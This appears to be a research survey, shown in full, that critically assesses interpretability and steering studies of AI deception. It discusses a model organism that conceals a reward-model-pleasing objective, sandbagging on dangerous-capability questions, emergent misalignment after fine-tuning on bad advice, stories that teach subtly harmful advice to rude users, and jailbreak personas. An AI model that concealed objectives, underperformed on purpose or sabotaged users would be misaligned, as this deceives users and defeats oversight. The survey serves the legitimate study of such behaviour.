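An omission is concealment only if the model has the omitted information. If the model has the supposed objective of pleasing reward models, it should follow a preference more often when the prompt attributes it to reward models than to someone else. Hoffend tested this with five new preferences, such as one for bullet points, attributing each in turn to reward models, peer reviewers and general readers. He sampled 50 answers to each of three questions for every combination of preference and source, 2,250 in total. The model complied in 80.0% of cases for reward models, 80.0% for peer reviewers and 78.4% for general readers.

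This test could easily have missed a real difference. It used a simple text search to check whether an answer complied, and any answer with more than three line breaks counted as using bullet points. An answer about bread that mentions an oven at 180 °C would count as naming a historical figure, because the digits "18" match the search's pattern for a date. Because Hoffend did not run the test without a stated preference, much of the 80% may be what the model would have written anyway.

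A similar test by Sheshadri and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They gave the model several news articles, one of which mentioned a preference held by reward models or by someone else, such as an academic reviewer, and then asked about an unrelated article. The Llama copy followed reward models' preferences only slightly more than other people's, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. In the original organism, built on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the gap grew by 11 percentage points over training. The original therefore seems to have learned to please reward models in particular, while the copy may have learned a large set of habits and a way of deflecting questions about them.

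Cooney and colleagues raise the same concern about trained models in general. They consider the evidence for the original organism among the strongest in the literature, because its behavior extended to biases left out of its training. For open models that don't reason in writing before they answer, they find it hard to rule out a conditioned response without an underlying belief. They also report that Llama 3.3 70B has limited ability to describe its own states. If the copy doesn't represent its objective, it isn't concealing that objective when it answers evasively.

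There is better evidence that the copy retains information about its habits. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, on hundreds of other Llama models with known behaviors, so that each model would describe its own behavior when asked. They then attached the adapter to the Llama copy and asked it 100 general questions. The copy reported 16 of its 52 behaviors with the adapter and 2 without it, so concealment training evidently hadn't erased the information. Even with the adapter, the copy never stated that it was optimising for reward-model scores. Shenoy and colleagues had trained the adapter to report one behavior per model, so it may be poor at naming a common cause behind many behaviors, but the copy may also not have that objective.

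## What changes when deception and roleplay features are turned up or down

Hoffend compared how active features were on finished replies. That comparison can't show whether the features influence what a model says, but researchers can test this by steering.

### Early demonstrations on Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues clamped the secrecy feature at five times its observed maximum and let Claude reason in a scratchpad, where it planned to lie to the user and keep a secret. They also clamped the internal-conflict feature at twice its maximum in the conversation where Claude falsely claims to have forgotten a word. With the clamp applied just before the reply, Claude revealed the word and explained that it can't forget things. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also led to an accurate answer.

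Turning up the internal-conflict feature made the answer honest, although someone who looked only at its activity before the false claim might have blamed it for the falsehood and turned it down. Perhaps a strong signal of conflict leads the model to write what conflicted people tend to say, which often includes admitting to a problem. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) highlights similar evidence in a footnote by Templeton and colleagues, who found that a feature's activity predicted the effect of removing it much less well than an estimate of its influence on the output did.

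The demonstrations are single examples, without success rates or comparisons with unrelated features. Templeton and colleagues also clamped a hatred feature at 20 times its maximum activation, and they warn that doing so may force the model into behavior it was trained to resist. Clamping may have forced the planned lie in the same way.

### An experiment on claims of consciousness

Chatbots usually deny being conscious, but some prompts lead them to claim that they have experiences. Nobody knows whether these claims are true. Berg and colleagues used steering to test whether the claims are roleplay. If they are, turning up features for roleplay and deception should produce more of them.

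To get models to report subjective experience, Berg and colleagues used a prompt that tells them to "focus on any focus itself", stay with the present state, and keep feeding their output back into their input. The prompt doesn't mention consciousness or experience. After the model responded, the researchers asked what, if anything, the direct subjective experience was. Seven GPT, Claude and Gemini models reported an experience in 66% to 100% of trials. In three control conditions, the models wrote about the Roman Empire, generated ideas about consciousness, or got the question straight away. Six of the seven then reported an experience in at most 2% of trials. The exception, Claude 4 Opus, did so in every trial when it got the question straight away, but in only 22% after writing about consciousness. Berg and colleagues suggest that mentioning consciousness triggers a disclaimer the model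 learned in training.

For the steering experiment they used Llama 3.3 70B and six features from Goodfire's autoencoder. They gave the model the self-referential prompt, let it respond, and then asked whether it was subjectively conscious in that moment, telling it to answer honestly and directly. They set one feature at a time to 13 strengths between −0.6 and +0.6 on Goodfire's scale, with ten trials at each strength. On the project's web page, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) give the share of trials in which the model said yes:

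| Feature label | −0.6 | −0.3 | No steering | +0.3 | +0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters pretending or feigning behavior | 90% | 70% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Maintaining deception or cover stories | 90% | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| The assistant is actively roleplaying | 100% | 90% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Tactical deception and misdirection | 70% | 70% | 30% | 0% | 10% |
| Acts of deception and dishonesty | 60% | 60% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
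| Instructions to maintain roleplay by concealing artificial nature | 100% | 90% | 30% | 0% | 0% |

Each trial in the main test suppressed or amplified two to four of the features together, chosen at random, at strengths between 0.4 and 0.6. The model said it was conscious in 96% of the 50 trials with the features suppressed and 16% of the 50 with them amplified.

The same steering also changed the model's answers on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The model answered truthfully 44% of the time with the features suppressed and 20% with them amplified. Suppression gave the better score in 28 of the 29 categories that could be compared.

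Berg and colleagues take these results as evidence against the explanation that the model is roleplaying when it claims experience. Turning the features down produced many more of these claims, so they suggest that the denials may be the roleplay. From the TruthfulQA result, they also suggest that the features could belong to a general honesty axis, which would affect statements about the world as well as about the model itself. They don't claim that Llama is conscious.

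They also describe an explanation that their experiment can't exclude. A model might learn to describe experiences by imitating human writing, without representing this as pretence, much as a child can sing a love song without pretending to be in love. Roleplay features would then have little to do with the model's claims of experience, even if those claims were empty. So the experiment tests only for empty claims that the model represents as pretence.

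### The missing comparisons

The 96% and 16% rates come from suppressing and amplifying the features jointly, so comparing them doesn't show how the unsteered model behaves. The web page gives 30% for all six features at zero strength, probably because the researchers used the same ten trials for each and got three yeses. Compared with that baseline, joint suppression adds 66 percentage points and joint amplification removes 14. Ten trials are too few to establish the decrease. The single-feature results average 13% over all the amplified settings. If the unsteered rate were also 13%, three or more yeses in ten trials would still occur about 14% of the time. So suppression fairly clearly makes a yes more common, but it is unclear whether amplification makes it less common. The argument against simple roleplay still holds, because it depends only on amplification not increasing the claims.

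Berg and colleagues report no unsteered TruthfulQA score. If Llama normally scored 60% on their version of the test, steering in either direction would lower its score, and the difference between 44% and 20% would only show that amplification lowers it more. The researchers also had another model classify each answer as "truthful" or "deceptive", which left no category for an honest mistake. The reported test statistic, t(816) = 6.76, doesn't fit the averages. With one right-or-wrong answer to each question in each condition, a gap between 44% and 20% would give a t of at least 9. This mismatch doesn't cast doubt on the difference itself, but it leaves unclear how the researchers calculated the scores.

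The paper and its appendices contain no trials with randomly chosen features. Without them, nobody can tell whether the effect is specific to deception features, or whether a similar amount of steering in an unrelated direction would also make Llama answer yes.

Berg and colleagues also do not report how active the six features were before steering. If Llama's denials of being conscious are roleplay, the roleplay features should be active during those denials. If the features are inactive, there is nothing to suppress, and negative steering pushes them below zero, as in the Qwen study.

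### Do the labels fit the results?

All ten trials with the feature "Instructions to maintain roleplay by concealing artificial nature" turned up to +0.6 ended without Llama claiming to be conscious. If the feature controlled what its label describes, turning it up should have made Llama pass itself off as a conscious being. One possible explanation is that the feature mainly represents being a machine, since that is what the model hides when it follows such instructions. Turning it up would then lead Llama to talk about being a machine, and turning it down would remove a reason to deny being conscious.

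The published replies fit this explanation. With the features amplified, Llama's replies describe it as a program, a machine and a system of code. One says it is "designed to maintain the illusion of awareness", and another calls its words "a fabrication of awareness". So amplification may add the theme of deception to the text without making the answer deceptive. In DeLeeuw and colleagues' lying game, turning the "tactical deception" feature fully up or down did not change whether the same model lied, which also counts against the idea of a general honesty axis.

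Suppression might simply make Llama more likely to say yes to anything. Against this, Berg and colleagues repeated the steering after the three control prompts, with 20 trials per condition, and got no claims of experience in either direction. That rules out a large bias towards yes only if the model's default no in those conditions was not too firm. The shift can be measured in log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

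Going from 30% to 96% raises the log-odds from −0.85 to 3.18, an increase of about 4.0. If the unsteered model says yes once in 10,000 control trials, the same increase would raise that rate to about 1 in 180, and the researchers would have a 71% chance of seeing no yes answers in 60 trials. Keeping the self-referential prompt and changing the final question would be more informative. The researchers could ask the model whether it lacks any experience, so that a claim of consciousness requires a no, or whether it is in Paris.

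Another possibility is that suppression removes a denial of consciousness that the company trained into the model. Berg and colleagues tested whether suppression switches off safety training in general by applying the same steering to prompts for violent, toxic, sexual, political and self-harm content, with 20 trials in each category. If it did, the model's answers should have become worse. On a scale from 1 to 5, average ratings under suppression stayed between 1.00 and 1.35. The toxicity rating was 2.05 under amplification, compared with 1.00 under suppression. The low ratings under suppression are good evidence against a general loss of safety training, but Llama could have learned to deny consciousness by a separate mechanism.

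Work on other models makes the narrower version plausible. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied how Gemma, Qwen and OLMo models report on concepts that researchers inject into their activations. Removing a direction associated with refusal increased these reports, though the paper warns that this method could also produce convincing but unfaithful ones. Trained refusals can evidently suppress some statements models make about themselves. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out partial removal of the training, and say researchers would need to test base models, which haven't had it.

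The steering may also have damaged the model without making it incoherent. The researchers stayed within the range that Goodfire considers most stable, and the amplified replies are grammatical. The suppressed replies are stranger and include "Yes. I am here. Now." and "Focus on the present state. Yes.", which echo the opening prompt. A model that had become worse at moving on from the exercise to a new question might answer in the same way.

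Nobody seems to have published an independent repetition of this steering experiment, although Goodfire's autoencoder is public.

### A disclaimer feature that removes disclaimers

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen based their objection to testing a feature at only one strength on a study of how small chatbots talk about themselves. One feature of Qwen3-1.7B had the label "AI self-disclaimer", because it was most active on replies such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions, but...". They steered it while asking the model eight questions about its identity, 12 times each, and counted the replies with a disclaimer:

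| Strength | Replies with a disclaimer | Replies that a standard detector flags as broken |
|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 3.1% | 10.4% |
| −500 | 72.9% | 0% |
| 0 | 87.5% | 0% |
| +500 | 34.4% | 0% |
| +1,000 | 0% | 2.1% |

Turning the feature either up or down made disclaimers rarer, whereas turning up a feature that produces disclaimers should make them more common, or at least no rarer. At +500, Qwen often answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead of giving a disclaimer. Asked whether it was sentient, it described itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection".

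The detector's 0% at +500 is misleading. It flags very short outputs and words or characters that repeat many times in a row, so it misses text that keeps repeating phrases. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore also measured lexical diversity, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. At +500 it was less than half its normal value. Only 12 of the 96 replies passed a stricter test that also checks for repeated phrases, compared with 89 without steering.

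A cleaner example came from a Gemma 2 2B feature whose label mentioned disclaimers and comparisons with humans. Turning it down to −200 reduced the share of replies with disclaimers from 97% to 61% and raised the share using a collective "we" from 6% to 100%. Lexical diversity barely changed, so the model's voice had changed but its output hadn't broken down. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 of Qwen's features and found no further convincing case. They don't know how common such changes of voice are.

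Moving Qwen along a single direction could replace a denial with contemplative talk, even when the researchers turned a disclaimer feature *up*. Llama's switch from denials to short statements about presence may likewise be a change of voice rather than a change in honesty. This is only an inference, since the models, features and autoencoders differ. Berg and colleagues also tested many strengths, and their results mostly moved in one direction, which favours their interpretation.

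### Several features at once

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also found an effect that appeared only when they steered several features together. They took three of Qwen's features, for philosophy of mind, self-disclaimers and wonder, whose directions had pairwise cosines of −0.02, 0.24 and 0.11. Turning any one of them down to −500 left recipes and tyre-changing instructions intact. Turning all three down to that strength produced a recipe with the right layout but meaningless contents, such as "Primary Ingredient: Tomato Vc. 100+". The other features apparently compensate when one is lost, but not when all three are.

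Steering three features also pushes the model further. For directions of length 1, the length of their sum is

‖w₁ + w₂ + w₃‖ = √(3 + 2(−0.02 + 0.24 + 0.11)) ≈ 1.91

so the joint push at −500 is nearly as long as a push of −1,000 along one feature. To separate the effect of direction from that of size, the researchers compared pushes that distorted the activations by about the same amount. If a push is at right angles to an activation h and *r* times as long, the steered activation h′ satisfies

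‖h′‖ / ‖h‖ = √(1 + r²)
cos(h′, h) = 1 / √(1 + r²)

With *r* = 1.2, the activation becomes 1.56 times as long, and its cosine similarity with the original is 0.64. The researchers measured roughly these values for the three features together, for the philosophy feature alone, and for random directions.

Meaningless codes of this kind appeared in 7 of 72 outputs with the three features turned down, in 1 of 90 with only the philosophy feature turned down, and in 6 of 2,400 with random directions. Five other sets of three features produced none in 360 outputs, though they often broke the text in other ways. The direction of steering therefore matters as well as its strength. But even random directions reduced lexical diversity by about a third, so an unsteered model is not enough of a control.

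The test most similar to the consciousness experiment used Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller relative of that experiment's model, with another of Goodfire's autoencoders. On ordinary tasks, turning down three features broke 5 of 24 outputs, while turning down one feature at the same strength broke none. When the researchers turned that one feature down further, so that the total change was as large as with all three, 3 of 24 outputs broke. With so few outputs, the difference between 5 and 3 could be due to chance. Changes of the same size in random directions broke none of 120 outputs.

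Steering several features at once probably made the total push larger in Berg and colleagues' main test too. If two to four features are pushed equally in perpendicular directions, the combined push is 1.4 to 2 times as large as a single one. This may be why joint suppression reached 96%, while the single features averaged between 75% and 85% at similar strengths. The calculation is rough because the same setting on Goodfire's scale may produce a larger push for some features than for others.

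### Labels and steering can fail separately

Ronge and colleagues tried to reproduce the main results from Claude 3 Sonnet on Llama 3.1 8B, using public autoencoders for all 32 layers. The basic method worked. For example, turning up a coffee feature changed the model's favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. Steering worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to produce chaotic text, and in late layers it had little effect.

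Other features were less predictable. A tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at strength 1, and to tennis only at strength 2. A feature for coffee's effects on health produced coffee at strength 5 but tea at 6, and the grammar began to break down at 8. One feature labelled "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff". Suppressing it in a sentence about a funeral made the model write "casket" instead of "coffin", which matched the feature's activity but showed that the label was wrong.

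These are examples rather than success rates. Ronge and colleagues used one fixed random seed, so some changes, such as baseball becoming soccer, could be variation that any small disturbance would cause. Still, someone who tested the tennis feature only at strength 2 would have seen nothing wrong with it.

*Behavior Is Not Representation*, by Shukla, examines the opposite problem, where steering changes behavior as intended but seems not to use the labelled feature. Shukla used four methods to make steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma 2 2B, then broke each vector down with an autoencoder. The feature for the intended concept was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases. The vectors with the largest effects on behavior were nearly perpendicular to the matching features. The labels may explain part of this mismatch, but steering can evidently move a model's output towards a concept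 through changes that have little to do with the feature named after it.

Sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test, gives a more direct view of the problem in Llama 3.3 70B. Researchers gave the model 1,000 multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It got 58.6% right when told to do its best and 15.6% when told to underperform. They then tried to restore its performance with 15 of Goodfire's features, including one labelled "Intentional misrepresentation of true capability or value for strategic advantage", and calculated

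recovery = (steered accuracy − 15.6%) / (58.6% − 15.6%)

Some features related to sandbagging or to being tested did better than unrelated ones, but only about as well as features for expertise and truthfulness. Turning up a feature for Japanese emoticons also helped, and the researchers couldn't explain why. A feature for emphasising accuracy and truthfulness had no significant effect. Telling the model that it was now in real use, not a test, worked well.

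The recovery score can rise simply because the model has been damaged. The questions have four options, so a model that guesses at random gets 25% right, which counts as a recovery of 22%. Earlier experiments showed that random noise can also restore the performance of a model told to underperform, apparently better than these features did. A deceptive instruction may just be easy to disrupt, so a feature that disrupts it need not represent deception.

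### Designing a sound steering test

Researchers repeating the consciousness experiment on Llama 3.3 70B would first record how active each feature is without steering. They would then use one set of prompts to choose which features to steer and how strongly, and test those choices on another set. They would also need many more unsteered trials, because an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 30% and a 16% rate of yes answers requires about 140 trials in each condition.

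The most important addition would be sets of unrelated features that are active about as often, steered in the same numbers and with the same total push, along with random directions of that length. Lim and colleagues did include 100 control groups of ten random features in their Qwen study, but drew them from their own list of deception features. Such a control can show whether the ten most common features matter more than the others on the list, but not whether deception features differ from unrelated ones. With *N* unrelated control sets, of which *k* change the answers at least as much as the deception features do, the researchers could calculate

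p = (k + 1) / (N + 1)

If the deception features had a larger effect than all of 99 control sets, p would be 0.01.

Researchers should also include in each condition some questions whose known answer is yes, some whose known answer is no, and an ordinary task on which they measure both accuracy and lexical diversity. For TruthfulQA, they should report the unsteered score and count wrong answers separately from incoherent ones.

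None of this would show that the features control honesty, because nobody can check the model's answer about consciousness. Researchers should therefore also test the same features at the same strengths on a lie they can check, such as the hotel assistant's when it knows the pool is closed. If the features belong to a general honesty axis, turning them down should make the assistant admit the closure more often, and turning them up should make it say more often that the pool is open. If the steering changed only what Llama says about being conscious, Berg and colleagues' honesty interpretation would be wrong.

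## Persona directions and the model's own character

Training experiments provide the best evidence that features representing other people's bad behavior can affect a model's own conduct. Training has lasting effects on a model, whereas steering changes it only while researchers intervene.

### Bad advice and a toxic persona

Fine-tuning means training a model further on a narrower set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security flaws also made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this *emergent misalignment*.

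In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI looked for the cause of emergent misalignment. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and produce sets of answers that were correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set and gave them 44 test questions. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on either kind of wrong answer caused broad misalignment, while training on correct answers didn't. For example, when a user needed money quickly, a model trained on wrong car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme or counterfeiting cash.

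To see what had changed inside, the researchers trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o, using text from before its chat training. For each feature they calculated

Δᵢ = mean strength after fine-tuning − mean strength before fine-tuning

with both averages taken over the test questions. They ranked the features by their average increase across nine misaligned models and steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000. They then tried the 40 most effective at many strengths and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent.

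The most effective was feature 10, which the researchers named the "toxic persona". In web text, it responds most strongly to quotes from morally questionable characters. These are not always fictional, as the three published excerpts are German airmen joking about wartime attacks, a mock-patriotic history of Texas and a report on an award for sexist remarks. Several of the other nine features are more closely related to fiction, with labels such as "sarcasm in fiction" and "conflict in fiction". In chatbot conversations, feature 10 responds to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get a model to break its rules. It is most active on jailbreaks that assign the model a rule-breaking character, and separates them from ordinary requests with an AUROC of 0.96 and from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93.

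Adding the feature's direction to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, in the style of a comically evil character. When offered one wish, it asked for unlimited control over everyone's lives. Subtracting the direction from the misaligned models reduced their misalignment. This second result is more convincing because the researchers had selected the ten features for their effect on the original model, which guaranteed some success there.

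Wang and colleagues also tested why training on bad advice would strengthen this feature. They steered the original model with the feature and measured how well the model predicted the training answers. Predictions improved for every set of wrong advice and got worse for nearly every set of correct advice. So training can make wrong answers more likely by strengthening the feature, which also brings out the character's other habits. The feature grew stronger when only 5% of the training examples were bad, before any test answer was misaligned. Misalignment appeared at 25% for subtly wrong health advice and at 75% for insecure code.

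Brief retraining nearly eliminated misaligned answers from the model trained on insecure code. The researchers used 35 training steps, with four correct examples per step. Training on secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%, and training on correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. But the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, and its toxic-persona feature didn't return to its original level. Good answers to general questions are therefore weak evidence that a model has lost the behavior that caused the misalignment.

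### Toxic is not the same as deceptive

Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, so it isn't a lying feature. Steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors.

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code that cheats its tests. The model gave no misaligned answers to the 44 questions, but on other tests it more often removed safety checks and confidently answered questions that required tools it didn't have. The researchers compared features again and found one that is very active in conversations where one character deceives another. Turning up this "deception" feature in the original GPT-4o increased the unsupported answers to the tool questions, while turning up the toxic persona feature did not.

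In this rare case, a feature for other people's deceit affected what a model told its own user. But the feature had the second-largest effect of 100 candidates on the same test used to choose it, so its real effect is probably smaller. The test also does not show that the model represented its answers as false. The feature also led the model to invent more facts about events after its training data ended, so it may promote bluffing in general.

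### Whether stories about villains are enough

The main finding also holds in other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. After this training, between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to eight open-ended questions were misaligned. The researchers compared each model with a copy trained on good advice in the same area, so that features for medicine or law would cancel out. Features for jailbreak characters, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay had become stronger, while those for refusals and the assistant's identity had become weaker. Most of the features that changed had no obvious connection to good or bad conduct.

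Vetter and colleagues chose 126 features by their labels and steered the well-behaved copies with them. Twenty-five caused misalignment without making the text incoherent. The strongest, a Gemma 3 27B feature for requests to act as a harmful or "uncensored" assistant, made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with 35% after fine-tuning. How much a feature rose during training didn't predict how much steering with it changed behavior. In three of the four models, the researchers also steered with 50 randomly chosen features that had changed about as much during training. Misalignment averaged 0.2% or less with these, compared with 2% to 5% with the features chosen by label. Berg and colleagues' experiment on claims of consciousness lacked this control.

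Turning up a Llama feature labelled "assistant role-claims" also helped, cutting the medical model's misaligned answers from 23% to 2%. It seems that a model can recover either when the bad character is weakened or when its usual one is strengthened.

Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for the ones that most strongly activated the harmful features, to find out where those features might come from. The results included descriptions of villains on fan sites, accounts of domination and abuse, and a lot of political opinion. The models' training data isn't public, so these pages only show the kind of text that may have shaped the features.

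The researchers then fine-tuned models on the pages. Training on lightly cleaned human writing produced at most 4.6% misaligned answers, and the model with that rate gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini turn the same material into questions and answers. Training on these raised misalignment to 10.4% in Gemma 3, with less than 10% of answers incoherent, while similar pairs based on random pages produced 4.0%. So the villainous content mattered only when it was written as an assistant's answers or in a model's style. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing character to the assistant role rather than create a new one.

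*Story Imprinting* (2026) shows that stories can have this effect without any examples of an assistant misbehaving. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write 6,000 short stories about people who ask others for help. In 100 of them, the helper gives good advice until someone insults her, and then gives subtly harmful advice in the same friendly tone. In ordinary chats afterwards, the model did the same in 16% of conversations where the user became rude, and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with rude users.

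The helper's sabotage is deceptive because she pretends to still be helping, so this is direct evidence that a model can pick up deceptive behavior from fiction. A model can even pick up a preference that a character hides. In another experiment, stories hinted through body language that a helper disliked spreadsheets, though she never said so and gave good advice about them. After training on these stories, Kimi K2.6 chose spreadsheet tasks less often.

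Models copy some characters more than others. In one set of stories, when someone told characters not to do something, the helpful ones mentioned bees and the dismissive ones mentioned crows. The assistant mostly picked up the habit of mentioning bees. A system prompt that made the assistant dismissive shifted it towards the dismissive characters' habits. If this holds for lying, a kind fictional adviser who quietly misleads people could influence an assistant more than an obvious villain. The stories in these experiments came from language models and repeated the same pattern many times, so an ordinary novel would probably have much less influence.

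### Persona vectors

Feature 10 emerged from a search through 2.1 million candidates. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) start with a trait instead. They prompt a model to show the trait and then to suppress it, and record its activations in both cases. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the resulting direction as a difference between two averages:

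v = mean activation when showing the trait − mean activation when suppressing it

Researchers can steer with v like any other direction. They can also use it to measure what training did, by calculating how far the average activation moved along it:

shift = (h̄ after − h̄ before) · v / ‖v‖

According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), persona directions both predict and control the personality changes that narrow training causes. If a persona direction v is (3, 4), which has length 5, and training moves the average activation by (1, 2), the shift along v is (1 × 3 + 2 × 4) / 5 = 2.2.

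When describing this work, *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) mentions sycophancy, a tendency to hallucinate, and ethical alignment, but not dishonesty. Hallucination is the closest of these to dishonesty, but a model that hallucinates may not represent its statement as false, so a direction that tracks hallucination well could miss a deliberate lie.

The method finds a direction for a trait by asking the model to act it out. If that direction also predicts whether a model will show the trait after training, then playing a trait and acquiring it must have something in common inside the model. The direction is therefore useful for monitoring training, but a high reading during a conversation could mean either that the model is playing the trait or that it has acquired it.

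Persona directions seem to form before a model is trained as an assistant. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted directions for four traits from early versions of OLMo 3 7B, which had only been trained to predict text, and found that these directions still steered the finished chat model. A direction may also exist even when researchers fail to extract it. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that the standard method failed for some traits, but recovered a working direction from a related fine-tuned model. A model that refuses to play a liar could therefore still have a direction for lying.

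### Where the default assistant sits

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet questions about itself and looked at the most active features, leaving out those that were also active when they asked about the weather. The remaining features concerned robots, destructive AI, consciousness, emotions, entrapment, and ghosts or spirits. The way the model represents itself seems to draw on familiar stories about AI. Another feature, for dialogue and assistants, was active on many chat-format prompts. Clamping it to minus two times its maximum activation made Claude drop its assistant persona and answer more like a human.

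Templeton and colleagues warn that a feature representing dangerous AI can be active without the model having malicious goals. Claude might use that feature to explain that it was trained to be harmless, just as it might use features for emotions to say that it has no emotions.

Lu and colleagues mapped the assistant's place among other characters more systematically. They chose 275 roles, including consultant, spy, ghost and hive, and wrote five prompts for each. Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role from each model. Another model judged whether each answer was in character. The researchers averaged the activations over the answers that passed to get a direction for each role, and used principal component analysis to find the axes along which the roles differed most.

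The first axis was very similar in all three models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, and bards, ghosts and tricksters at the other. The models' default character was almost at the consultants' end, only 3% of the axis's range from the edge. On the next nine axes it was much nearer the middle. Lu and colleagues then defined the *Assistant Axis* more directly:

axis = mean activation of the default assistant − mean of the role directions

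Steering a model away from the assistant end made it more likely to take on another identity. When Qwen was given the role of a debugger and asked its name, it normally said it was Qwen, a language model. With some steering it answered as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience, and with more steering it answered as "C-17", who prays to the god of the code. Strong steering often led to mystical or theatrical language, similar to the contemplative replies in Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's disclaimer experiment.

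To a user who doesn't know about the prompt, Alex Carter would be a false identity. But the researchers assigned the role, so the example shows deeper immersion in it rather than a tendency to lie.

Models also drifted away from the assistant end without steering, mainly in conversations about emotional problems or the model's own nature. Lu and colleagues found only slight drift in coding conversations of up to 15 turns. *ContextEcho* (2026), which measured drift from the models' answers, found substantial drift for some models in much longer coding sessions.

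Distance from the assistant end of the axis is a fairly weak predictor of bad behavior. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role, asked it an unrelated question, measured its position on the axis, and then made a harmful request. The correlation between position and harmful answers was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounted for 15% to 27% of the variation. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant end, but Qwen gave more harmful answers as the demon.

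To test whether the axis has a causal role, the researchers stopped models from moving too far along it. With v scaled to length 1, their method, *activation capping*, replaces each activation h with

h′ = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

If the limit τ is 10, the formula adds 3v to an activation that reaches only 7 along the axis and leaves one that reaches 12 unchanged. Capping several layers at once reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on jailbreaks that assign the model a character, with no overall loss on four tests of ability.

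Other changes in behavior may accompany movement along the Assistant Axis without depending on it. *Social Priors* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 3 32B on descriptions of AI users, which moved the model along the axis. Capping that movement didn't change how much the model endorsed the worldview it had learned.

The axis is also a poor candidate for a lie detector, because a dishonest consultant could sound exactly like an assistant. Traits such as "transparent" fall towards the assistant end, and "enigmatic" and "subversive" towards the other, but none of Lu and colleagues' tests measured lying. In Qwen, spies and saboteurs stand out on the third axis, where the default assistant is nearer the middle.

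The default character's position also depends on the language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) compared assistant directions from other languages with the English Assistant Axis. The average cosine similarity was 0.73 for languages with plenty of training text and 0.60 for those with little. A threshold set on English conversations may not work for the same model in another language.

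### Depicting, playing and becoming a liar

An assistant can write a scene about a dishonest receptionist, play that receptionist in a game, or mislead a real guest. These cases differ in what the user knows and in whether anyone asked the assistant to pretend, though on one view all three are roleplay because the assistant is itself a character.

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, compared features for similar situations in Gemma 3 4B. The model answered emotional messages as itself and as four assigned characters (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog), and also wrote stories about people with strong emotions. The researchers looked at the tokens between the user's message and the reply, and at the words "you" and "I". They kept features that distinguished the settings and had a clear effect when steered, and then counted how many each pair of settings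 shared:

| Settings compared | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant and roleplay | 30 | 44 | 24 |
| Roleplay and story | 7 | 14 | 7 |
| Assistant and story | 1 | 7 | 4 |

When the model plays an assigned character, many of the features associated with the assistant remain active. Turning up some of the early-layer features made the model interrupt a roleplay to comment on how it would play the part. Story characters lacked nearly all of the features associated with the assistant. Part of this difference may come from the prompts, because the assistant and the assigned characters received many of the same messages, while the stories began with a different kind of request, though Danilov and colleagues did remove features that depended on the exact wording of the instructions.

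They also found features for what they call Immersive Simulation Mode, which were active in both roleplay and stories and usually inactive in the assistant. These features could help show whether a false statement is part of a performance, although none of the four characters was a liar. The default assistant also sometimes entered this mode when a user expressed strong emotions, so the mode doesn't prove that anyone asked for a performance.

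A single reading from the toxic-persona feature can't separate the three cases. It is active on quotes from unpleasant people, on prompts that ask the model to play one, and on ordinary questions after harmful training. What distinguishes the last case is that the feature has become more active on questions that don't call for such a character. A study of deception would need the same comparison, for example with the hotel assistant that knows the pool is closed:

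| | Depicting a liar | Playing a liar on request | Deceitful by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the guest asks for | A story about a dishonest receptionist | A game with a dishonest receptionist | Whether the pool is open |
| Who hears the false claim | Another character | A guest who knows it is a game | A guest who wants the truth |
| Answer to a plain question in a new conversation | Honest | Honest | False |
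| Deception feature during that answer, compared with before training | Unchanged | Unchanged | Stronger, if it tracks the behavior |

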